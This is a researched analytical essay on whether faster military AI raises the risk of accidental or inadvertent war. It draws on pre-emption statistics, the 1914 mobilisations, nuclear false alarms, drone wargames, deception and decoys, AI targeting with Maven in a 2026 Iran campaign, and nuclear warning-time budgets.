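Pre-emptive wars have been rare, which suggests that fear of being struck first does not often push peaceful governments into war. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter examined the 67 wars between states in a standard academic list for 1816 to 1980, and asked whether each attacker had struck mainly because it believed that an enemy attack was imminent. Only three wars qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. A Carnegie Council essay on striking first lists the same three.

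The 1967 war is the clearest of the three. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours. Striking first gave Israel an enormous advantage, yet its government had argued for about two weeks over whether to strike. In October 1973, Israel had only hours of warning that Egypt and Syria would attack. The prime minister, Golda Meir, still refused her chief of staff's request for a pre-emptive air strike because she feared that Israel would lose American help. Political consequences of this kind can stop a government from striking first even when its generals see a clear military advantage.

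Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, arrived at a much larger figure, estimating that 29% of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range from 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. A government starts a preventive war because it expects to have to fight eventually and thinks that waiting will make things worse. Lindley generally counted a war if a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. This method cannot separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, because the databases do not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. Preventive wars probably account for most of the difference between the two counts. Some writers use "pre-emptive" even more loosely. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's online reading room, calls the American atomic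 bomb project a pre-emptive race against Nazi Germany.

The narrower count is more relevant to the argument about speed, because a government considering a preventive war usually has months to think. Faster software would not hurry it much, though fear of a rival's future AI might be one of its reasons for attacking. Lindley's figures do suggest that fear can drive states to attack stronger opponents. The states that started pre-emptive or preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas those that attacked to change the existing order had at least twice the power of their targets.

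Reiter's count is good evidence that pre-emptive war is rare, and leaders had more than minutes to decide in all three of his cases. The count is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because one of the three was the First World War. It also leaves out crises that nearly ended in pre-emption and inadvertent wars that began in other ways.

### The railway timetables of 1914

The First World War is the usual example of a war that military speed made harder to stop. The historian A. J. P. Taylor made this case in *War by Timetable*. In 1914 the great powers planned to mobilise by calling up millions of reservists and sending them to the frontier by train. Whichever side finished first would have more men in the opening battles, so the planners scheduled the trains tightly and dreaded any change. Germany, which had the most dangerous plan, expected to fight France and Russia together. Russia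 would mobilise more slowly, so Germany meant to defeat France before Russia was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, German leaders felt that they were running out of time, and Germany's own mobilisation led straight into an invasion of Belgium.

Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany demanded that Russia stop, and it declared war on 1 August. That same day the Kaiser, misled by a report that Britain would keep France out of the war, asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that this was impossible.

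In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that leaders in both capitals understood that German mobilisation meant war and that Russian general mobilisation would bring it on. He rejects the idea that the timetables left them no choice. The tsar's behaviour fits this account. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day. According to Trachtenberg, the Russians went ahead because they had concluded that war was coming anyway. The debate over what leaders knew and intended has continued, including in the H-Diplo/ISSF forum *New Light on 1914?* (2017), to which Trachtenberg contributed an article.

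Earlier crises also suggest that the timetables were not enough to cause the war. The moderator of a discussion in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) points out that the powers had managed previous crises in the Balkans without a general war, and that some historians now call the war of 1914 improbable. The armies relied on railways in those crises too. The timetables may also have been less rigid than Moltke said. General Hermann von Staab, who had run the army's railway section, published a book after the war to show that he could have sent most of Germany's armies east.

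Trachtenberg's account still leaves a role for speed. Once the Russians thought war was unavoidable, each day of delay looked dangerous, and this gave them a reason to stop negotiating. Studies of leaders' messages from that summer suggest that the leaders felt increasingly short of time. In terms of the earlier sum, the crisis had raised *p*, the chance they gave to an attack, and the timetables had raised *b*, the loss they expected if the enemy moved first.

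They probably had *b* wrong. Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed the opposite, and the German chancellor expected a "brief storm". If Van Evera is right, a few days' head start was worth much less than the generals thought, and leaders took risks to gain very little. Johnson reports overestimates of American AI among Chinese analysts, which could have the same effect.

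### False alarms and deadly incidents

Leaders in 1914 had days to decide, but in a nuclear alarm they may have only minutes. Borning (1987) explains that these short warning times made computers necessary for analysing the data. On 9 November 1979, screens at the command in Colorado that watched for attacks on North America showed a large number of Soviet missiles on their way. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers directly checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

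On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because ground radar had not confirmed it, he did not think the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it, though with even less time than he had.

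Although these episodes can be read as proof that someone always stops to check, the management scholar Paul Bracken suspected that the network connecting warning systems to weapons must be unstable because it was so large and complicated. Most writers, according to a review of his *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in the New York Review of Books, treat the danger as if it were entirely in the hands of national leaders. The 1979 alarm gives some support to Bracken's suspicion, since the fighters took off before anyone had found the error.

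States have also fired on each other, deliberately or by mistake, without going to war. In 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people on board, and President Nixon decided not to retaliate. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with missiles and killed 37 sailors, but Iraq apologised and the United States accepted that the attack was a mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without starting a wider war. Turkey and Russia did not go to war after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015. In 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not fire back.

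These incidents were not cherry-picked from a long list of disasters. The databases Lindley used contain about 2,300 disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, but only 79 major wars. Even if all 79 wars had been inadvertent, there would have been only about one for every 29 disputes.

### Restraint or luck

Disputes in general seldom lead to war, but there have been far fewer nuclear alarms and crises, and a short run of good outcomes is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a historian lists 20 of them, none of which led to war. If each carried a 1% risk of war, the chance of getting through all 20 would be 82%. At 3.4% it would be 50%, and at 14% about 5%. The list therefore can't show whether the people involved were very careful or were less careful and got lucky. The nuclear record is also biased toward good outcomes, because few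 historians would have survived a general nuclear war in 1979 to record it.

The peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis is weak evidence about how likely war was. Stigler (2016) recounts in *The Danger of False Peril* that President Kennedy put the chance of war "between one in three and even", then asks whether the threat was really so serious. Reiter thinks the crisis was much less dangerous than commonly believed. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the risk was equally likely to be one in three or one in a hundred. After the crisis ended peacefully, that person should be only about 60% confident in the lower figure, because peace was the more likely outcome under both.

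How a crisis ended is more informative than the fact that it ended. This is one reason Reiter concentrates on the Cold War, whose archives let historians see what leaders were considering. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, the outcome depended on having a second sensor that did not share the fault and enough time to consult it. These cases are somewhat reassuring for armed forces that keep both safeguards, but much less so for those that give up either.

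The deadly incidents that ended peacefully happened when governments could wait without much danger. Nixon had days to consider the loss of the reconnaissance plane, and North Korea could not have disarmed the United States in that time. Waiting carried very little risk, so he would have needed to be almost certain of an attack before striking first. Incidents like this are good evidence that deaths alone do not push governments into war, but weak evidence of how a government would act if it expected to lose its missiles or command posts by waiting.

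None of these events happened at machine speed, and in each of them people had a chance to hesitate, ask questions or refuse before the fighting spread. Reiter thinks the periods before and after 1945 are not closely comparable, because aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications have since made inadvertent war much less likely. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the record to AI, because if technology could lower the risk that much, it might also raise it. The years since 1945 could then be as poor a guide to a crisis between automated forces as 1914 is to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The lack of comparable cases is a problem for both sides, however, since those who fear a flash war have no example of one between states and must rely on analogies and models.

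### Wars that are both chosen and inadvertent

Suppose Brevan's president has ten minutes to respond to an alarm caused by glare. She believes the alarm and orders a launch. She has chosen the war, so by the MIT essay's test it is not inadvertent. But neither government set out to fight, and she would not have given the order if she had known the alarm was false.

Mistakes are common in wars that leaders choose. Lindsay argues that when a war breaks out, at least one side must have misjudged the balance of power or interests, because otherwise both would have preferred a deal to fighting. *The Past and Future of War* attributes systemic wars, the kind that engulf the great powers, to miscalculations about other states' resolve or military strength, and holds that states rarely start them by choice. Lindley reports that states that started wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but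 only 33% after 1945, and believes the drop reflects growing miscalculation. The figures cannot prove this, since a government may judge its risks correctly and still lose.

These errors support the argument about speed only if haste caused them or more time would have corrected them, and often neither is true. European generals had believed in the power of the attack for years before 1914, and another week of diplomacy would hardly have changed their minds. Russia spent months gathering troops before it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and still badly misjudged how the Ukrainians would fight.

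A false missile alarm is different because evidence against it usually arrives within minutes, even if that evidence is only that no missiles land. A few more minutes can therefore prevent a war. Many questions in a crisis lie between these two extremes. If Aldia destroys Brevan's radar, an extra day gives Aldia time to explain that it did not know the radar was part of the missile warning system, but this helps only if Brevan believes the explanation.

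## The view that speed can buy time, or that its effect depends on conditions

Software that gives leaders a few more minutes to identify a false missile alarm could prevent a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", though a human decision must stay in the loop. Horowitz warns about speed, but he also writes that missiles are getting faster and that recognizing a launch sooner could "buy back time" for the person who has to respond.

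### Time to check or time to fire

An incoming missile's flight time limits how long a leader has to decide, and software cannot extend that limit. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* puts the time an American president would have at tens of minutes at best, and perhaps much less. If warning crews need less of that time, the leader could use the minutes saved, but standing orders determine whether the leader gets them.

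In the earlier example of Brevan's president, an Aldian missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, Brevan's crews need 4 minutes to launch, and software has cut the time for confirming a radar report from 6 minutes to 1. If Brevan also has a second radar far from the first, that radar cannot detect the missile until minute 8, because the missile is below its horizon until then.

If Brevan's orders are to wait for both radars, the software helps. The second report still arrives at minute 8, which leaves 3 minutes to decide. But the president hears of the alarm at minute 1 instead of minute 6, so she has 7 minutes rather than 2 to gather her ministers and telephone Aldia before the second report.

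If the orders are to launch as soon as crews confirm the first radar's report, the same software makes a mistaken war more likely. Without it, the crews started the launch at minute 6 and the missiles left at minute 10. That delay was an unintended safeguard, because a clear screen on the second radar at minute 8 gave the crews two minutes to stop. With the software, the missiles leave at minute 5, three minutes before the second radar reveals the error.

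Changing doctrine can give leaders far more time than software can. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* contrasts launch on warning, which may leave only minutes, with situations in which leaders could deliberate for days or weeks. But a government can safely choose to wait that long only if its forces can survive an attack.

The time saved may also not be used for deliberation. Horowitz warns that a state that fully trusts its warning software might employ fewer watch officers, or none, leaving nobody to use the extra minutes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) expects the move from analogue to digital nuclear command systems to bring speed and resilience, but also unprecedented cyber, space and electronic vulnerabilities. An earlier alarm helps less if officers must spend the extra minutes checking whether an intruder in the system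 caused it.

### Steadier judgement and better information

Software might also make fewer mistakes than the people it helps. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly errors in war. A program doesn't tire, so long hours of monitoring an empty sky don't change how it processes data.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, consider software that advises leaders on escalation but has no connection to the launchers. They drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. They write that such software, if effective, could reduce human error and the risk of miscalculation. For instance, it could correct a minister who mistook a sensor's accuracy for the chance of an attack, though it would have little data on how likely the rival was to attack. Many of the experts worried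 that an enemy could hack the software, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs.

The best historical support for the idea that information calms rivals comes from satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) compared the spread of reconnaissance satellites with disputes between states. In a Lowy Institute article, Early and Gartzke write that their data cover 1950 to 2010 and that satellites appear to have contributed to peace by making surprise attacks harder. States with satellites also tend to be rich and well armed, so the satellites' own effect is hard to isolate. The benefit also did not depend on speed, since early American satellites dropped their film by parachute and analysts often saw the pictures days or weeks later.

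The effect also depends on what the information is about. Both countries are safer if Aldia can see that Brevan's tanks are still in their barracks, but if Aldia can see where Brevan has parked its mobile nuclear missiles, Brevan has to worry about losing them.

### When nobody is on board

Uncrewed aircraft could also slow a crisis by reducing the pressure to avenge a loss. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tension was already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The World (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. Trump likewise said at the time that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But he also said that he had called off air strikes on Iran about ten minutes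 before they were due, so even the loss of an uncrewed aircraft nearly led to strikes.

A single incident cannot show whether a president held back because the aircraft had no crew or because of a general wish to avoid war. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tried to isolate the effect of having no crew. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its four crew members were dead. Everything else was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

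All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes. Two of them would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the drone teams recommended strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. These teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams favoured strikes, the chance that those would be the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.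 Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It publicly ignored Turkey shooting down a drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the next month, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

All the players were American, and none had to answer to voters or face an opposing team that could retaliate. The drones had human pilots on the ground, and the players had time to talk. Their restraint is therefore better evidence of how a government would decide to respond to a lost drone than of how two swarms would behave once they were firing at each other. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg treats the effect of more autonomous drones as an open question.

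The main objection is that incidents may become more common if their consequences are milder. If shooting down a drone rarely brings retaliation, a rival has less reason to hold fire, and Lin-Greenberg found this readiness to shoot in a further wargame. The side that sends the drone can also take risks that it would not take with a pilot. MIT News reports that Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard in his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, and Schleusener quotes his phrase for the result, "more but milder conflicts".

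Whether that is safer depends on how many more incidents there are and how much milder the responses are. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft carries a 2% risk of war and shooting down a drone carries a 0.5% risk. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones then lowers the total risk only if there are fewer than four times as many shootdowns. Nobody knows the real ratio between the two risks, and it can't be calculated from the wargames because they measured how harshly teams would respond, not how often the response would lead to war.

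### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz thinks pessimists and optimists may both be right, at different times. His 2026 theory starts from the difference between how well a technology works and how well its users think it works.

Automation bias is most likely early on, when users expect too much, and he considers this the most dangerous period. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft because of misplaced confidence in the system meant to tell friend from foe. A government that expects too much might trust a warning program too far, or gamble in a crisis because it overestimates how much of the enemy's forces its surveillance has found.

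Accidents and disappointments can then make users distrust the technology even as it improves. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better breech-loading ones had become available, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a warning centre, distrust could cause a war if officers dismissed a program that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

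With enough experience, users' expectations come to match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration. Officers then know when to rely on a program and when to check it. He thinks the match need not be perfect, since a little too much doubt about a good missile-warning program is a useful precaution. Not every technology goes through the whole cycle. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and people's expectations rose with them.

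It is especially hard to learn how much to trust a missile warning program. A crew that works with one for ten years will learn how often it raises false alarms, but unless somebody attacks, the crew will never learn how often it misses a real attack. And if engineers replace the program every year, officers may base their trust on a version that is no longer in use.

The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. Horowitz expects less risk if AI becomes reliable quickly or stays so poor that no army wants to use it, and the most risk if it is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious faults. AI has already advanced faster than some of the forecasts he cites. In a 2017 survey, researchers expected on average that AI would take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, but AI systems were doing it in 2026. Such progress may make governments more willing to trust AI to recognise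 missiles, even though skill at mathematics does not make it reliable at that task.

### Who has reason to automate

Horowitz also argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces dangerously.

Suppose that two countries, Aldia and Brevan, are each considering an automatic launch system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. Aldia keeps its missiles in submarines and estimates a 95% chance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, which the system would raise to 97%. Brevan has a few missiles at known sites and estimates a 40% chance, which the system would raise to 80%. For the same risk of accidental launch, Aldia's chance of being able to retaliate would rise by 2 percentage points and Brevan's by 40.

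Horowitz applies this reasoning to real states. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of their nuclear forces, whereas Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional arms, has pursued a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with safer arsenals. North Korea's 2022 law fits this expectation. It requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, although "automatic" may mean that officers, rather than a machine, are authorized in advance to launch.

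Leaders have to be confident that both their weapons and the people who give the orders would survive an attack. Soviet leaders had thousands of warheads, many of them in submarines, but still built Perimeter because they feared losing their commanders.

If a state that had long trusted its retaliatory forces gave a machine authority to launch, or removed people from checking alarms, that would be clear evidence against the theory. A series of insecure states that could have automated but chose not to would also count against it. Both tests need evidence of a state's confidence that is independent of the automation itself, such as internal documents or spending on safer basing. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a secure state that automated by saying it secretly felt insecure.

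China may prove a difficult case for Horowitz's theory. It has been building a larger arsenal that would be harder to destroy, yet the Pentagon reports that China is moving towards launch on warning. This does not refute the theory, because launch on warning does not require AI and China may still fear a disarming strike. But the theory will look weaker if China's forces become less vulnerable and it still automates more of its response.

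Horowitz also suggests a rival explanation for some of the same behaviour, which is that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or turn their weapons on the regime. North Korea's government has reason to fear both its officers and a foreign attack, so researchers will not be able to tell from its choices which fear mattered more. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and all are secretive, so there will be few better comparisons, and the evidence that Horowitz finds lacking may take a long time to appear.

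### Hiding from the machines

Confidence in a second strike depends on whether an enemy can find the weapons, and AI may raise or lower that confidence. Horowitz accepts that drones and software could track mobile launchers, but he doubts that an attacker could rely on them. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once and send the positions to its own weapons, and the launchers would keep moving while those weapons were on their way. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate. Better software removes only some of these obstacles.

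Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe "fog of war machines", programs that would plan how to use decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment so that the enemy's sensors collect data nobody can interpret. The hider knows its own forces and can model them fully, while the searcher has to work from incomplete data, some of which the hider has planted.

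*Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Geist 2023) adds an argument from computer science, which *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) explains. Sensor data usually fit many possible situations. Extra data rule some out, but they also increase the computation needed, sometimes faster than armies can add computing power. If a satellite photographs 10 identical trucks twice, an hour apart, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two sets. With 20 trucks, there are more than two quintillion. Software can match two sets without checking every possibility, but no known method can guarantee the best match quickly in every case when there are three or more sets.

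This limit is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Lin notes, it applies to the worst cases, and an attacker might never meet one or might manage with an approximate answer. He puts more weight on the countermeasures a threatened state will take. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and scattered metal strips to confuse it. Suppose Brevan has 50 launchers and Aldia has 200 warheads to aim at them. If Aldia can find every launcher, it can destroy them all. If Brevan adds 450 decoys that Aldia cannot tell apart from the real launchers, the warheads will destroy about 20 real launchers on average, leaving about 30.

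Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws the hopeful conclusion that deception could allow nuclear deterrence to hold. On Horowitz's theory, deception would also give states less reason to automate. But this works only if Brevan's ministers believe in their decoys, and Geist and Blumenthal quote Paul Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove that a deception will work. Aldia's beliefs also matter. If Aldia knows it cannot pick out the real launchers, it has good reason to hold back, but if it wrongly thinks it has identified them all, the decoys may have encouraged the attack they were supposed to prevent. Geist and Lohn likewise warn that a tracking system can be destabilising if others merely think it works, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does.

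Deception mostly harms warning and reassurance. Geist and Blumenthal expect "a more jittery world", in which even a sincere attempt at openness could look like a trick. According to Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist thinks states will have to protect themselves by impairing their rivals' view of events. But the satellites that search for Brevan's launchers may also be the ones that would show Aldia no attack was coming. If Brevan blinded them, it could create the pressure that Posen feared.

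Deception also makes the minutes that faster software saves less useful. Brevan's president can use that time to compare two radars, but if an intruder has fed both the same false signal, she will learn very little from their agreement.

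## How much time AI saves, and whether leaders get less of it

So far AI has sped up the search for targets more than any other part of war, though by less than some well-known figures suggest. Most of those figures come from the armed forces, and they are more often counts of targets or staff than measurements of time.

### Counting targets

In a 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. That is more than a 700-fold rise, but it compares peacetime years with days of war. Between the wars of 2014 and 2023, the pace of strikes rose about fourfold. Israeli forces struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in about seven weeks in 2014, or roughly 100 a day, and by Israeli counts about 15,000 in the first 35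 days of the war that began in October 2023, or roughly 430 a day. Some of that increase probably came from looser rules on what to attack.

The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that another program, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer told the magazine he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it lets software identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

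The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then works out which unit is best placed to strike each target. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 people in an American army corps, using Maven, had matched the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares a demonstration with a real war, and it counts staff, so it reveals little about speed or mistakes.

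Another common figure is 1,000 an hour. In 2024, this was a goal for the number of tactical decisions Maven would help a commander process, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that by March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency oversaw Maven, was saying that the system could already make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, the software needs less than four seconds for each recommendation, but the person who has to approve it may need far longer.

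Recommendations can also be wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven may well have improved since, but if it makes more errors than the analysts it replaces, people have to spend some of the time it saves catching them.

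In Ukraine, much of the gain in speed came from connecting people who already had the information. Ukrainian gunners credited GIS Arta, a program that passes each target to a suitable gun, with cutting the wait for a shot from about 20 minutes to one or two. This depended more on shared maps and good communications than on AI. Automatic targeting on drones has had mixed results. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that it catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

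### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. But Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* reports that Admiral Cooper, the American commander, called the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Planners in 2003 managed about half as much without Maven, so the tenfold figure must refer to something else, perhaps what a staff of the same size could do.

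Cooper said AI had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, but he did not specify which tasks. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations, gave a specific example. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, he credited AI with cutting the time that threat information takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Neither commander published measurements with his claim. The speed in Conley's example also protects people, since a pilot who learns of a missile battery sooner can fly around it.

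The Cove, an Australian Army website, divides the first 12 hours by about 900 strikes and calculates that the opening pace left less than 48 seconds for a person to review each target. That would be right if one person had reviewed every target in turn during those hours. If 100 teams had shared the work, each would have had 80 minutes per target. Planners had also finished much of the target list before the strikes began.

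The pace then fell. The Washington Institute puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a count by CSIS, a Washington research institute, in which the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Maven had not become slower, so aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets must have set the limit. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that by July Cooper was saying his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. A faster campaign could in principle lower the risk of escalation by ending a war sooner, but this war was still going on in late November.

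### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that walls had separated the school from the compound by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

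The United States has not officially disclosed whether AI played a part. In March the defence secretary's office and Central Command, which ran the campaign, would not say, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation.

Officials who worked on that investigation told the Los Angeles Times anonymously that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The officials also blamed cuts that had reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one.

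Other accounts put less weight on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people who had selected the target in advance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking.

Either way, the mistake was years old before the software processed it. Haste seems to have mattered because it removed chances to notice the error. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and no civilian-protection specialist looked at the site. But the hours saved could have been used to check the targets. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines old intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the function told the Los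 Angeles Times that it has already found some.

The strike on Minab came after war had begun that morning, so it did not start one. An outdated entry of the same kind could be more dangerous in a crisis. For example, Aldia's database might list a Brevanese radar as ordinary air defence when Brevan had connected it to its nuclear warning network five years earlier.

### A time budget for a nuclear warning

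The calculation that gave Brevan's president five minutes gives very different results for real countries, mainly because flight times differ. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine may take 10 to 15 minutes, or less if the submarine is close. Leaders faced very short warnings long before military AI. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have hit the White House within six or eight minutes.

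India and Pakistan are closer still. A missile would take about seven minutes to fly the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and New Delhi. Over such short distances, a missile on its most efficient path coasts for roughly the square root of 2*d*/*g*, where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Here that is a little over six minutes, and the time the engine burns accounts for the rest.

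The table shows the flight time minus the time a country needs for its own steps. The times for those steps, in minutes, are round-number assumptions and are the same in each case to make comparison easier.

| | Land-based, Russia–United States | Submarine-launched | India–Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Detecting the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing the warning | 3 | 3 | 3 |
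| Reaching and briefing the leader | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the leader** | **17** | **−1** | **−6** |
| Left if AI saves 3 minutes | 20 | 2 | −3 |

A negative number means the enemy missile would land before the leader's own missiles could launch. Published estimates for an American president facing land-based missiles are usually under 17 minutes, and often under 10, partly because they allow for slower steps and a margin of safety.

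AI saves little time on detection, since a satellite cannot see a rocket's flame before the rocket rises above the clouds. It could save the most on assessment, by comparing a track with known missiles and with other sensors. In the last row, assessment is assumed to take one minute instead of three. The briefing is also assumed to be a minute shorter, because software can place calls and prepare a summary, although it cannot make a sleeping president alert. Sending the order is already fast, and most of the remaining time goes to people checking codes and turning keys. A government could cut that time sharply only by removing some of those people.

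The same three minutes have different effects in the three cases. Against land-based missiles, they give the leader somewhat longer to question the alarm. In the submarine case, they make launch on warning possible when it was not before. That may tempt a government that had relied on weapons able to survive an attack to plan on launching on warning instead, with only two minutes to spare.

The software doesn't help India or Pakistan launch in time. Their leaders can prepare to absorb a strike and then retaliate, as India's declared policy assumes, or they can delegate launch authority in advance. The shortest flight times therefore create the strongest reason to take the leader out of the decision, and faster assessment doesn't remove that reason.

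On these figures, AI used for warning does not leave a leader with less time unless her government uses the gain to launch earlier.

### Why wars still start slowly

Most decisions to start or widen a war do not begin with a missile warning, and software has changed their pace much less. Forces have to travel, and ammunition has to be in the right place. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* shows Cooper aboard an aircraft carrier already in the Arabian Sea on 7 February, three weeks before the war began. Ukraine planned its June 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases for more than 18 months, though the attack itself took minutes.

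Making one task 100 times faster need not make a campaign 100 times faster, because the other tasks still take time. American air forces plan their routine sorties on a 72-hour cycle that, according to CSET, is decades old. If staff need 8 hours to choose a target and 72 more to plan the flight that will bomb it, software that cuts the 8 hours to a minute shortens the whole process by only about 10%. Aircraft already in the air can hit urgent targets much sooner, and CSET thinks AI could also shorten the planning cycle.

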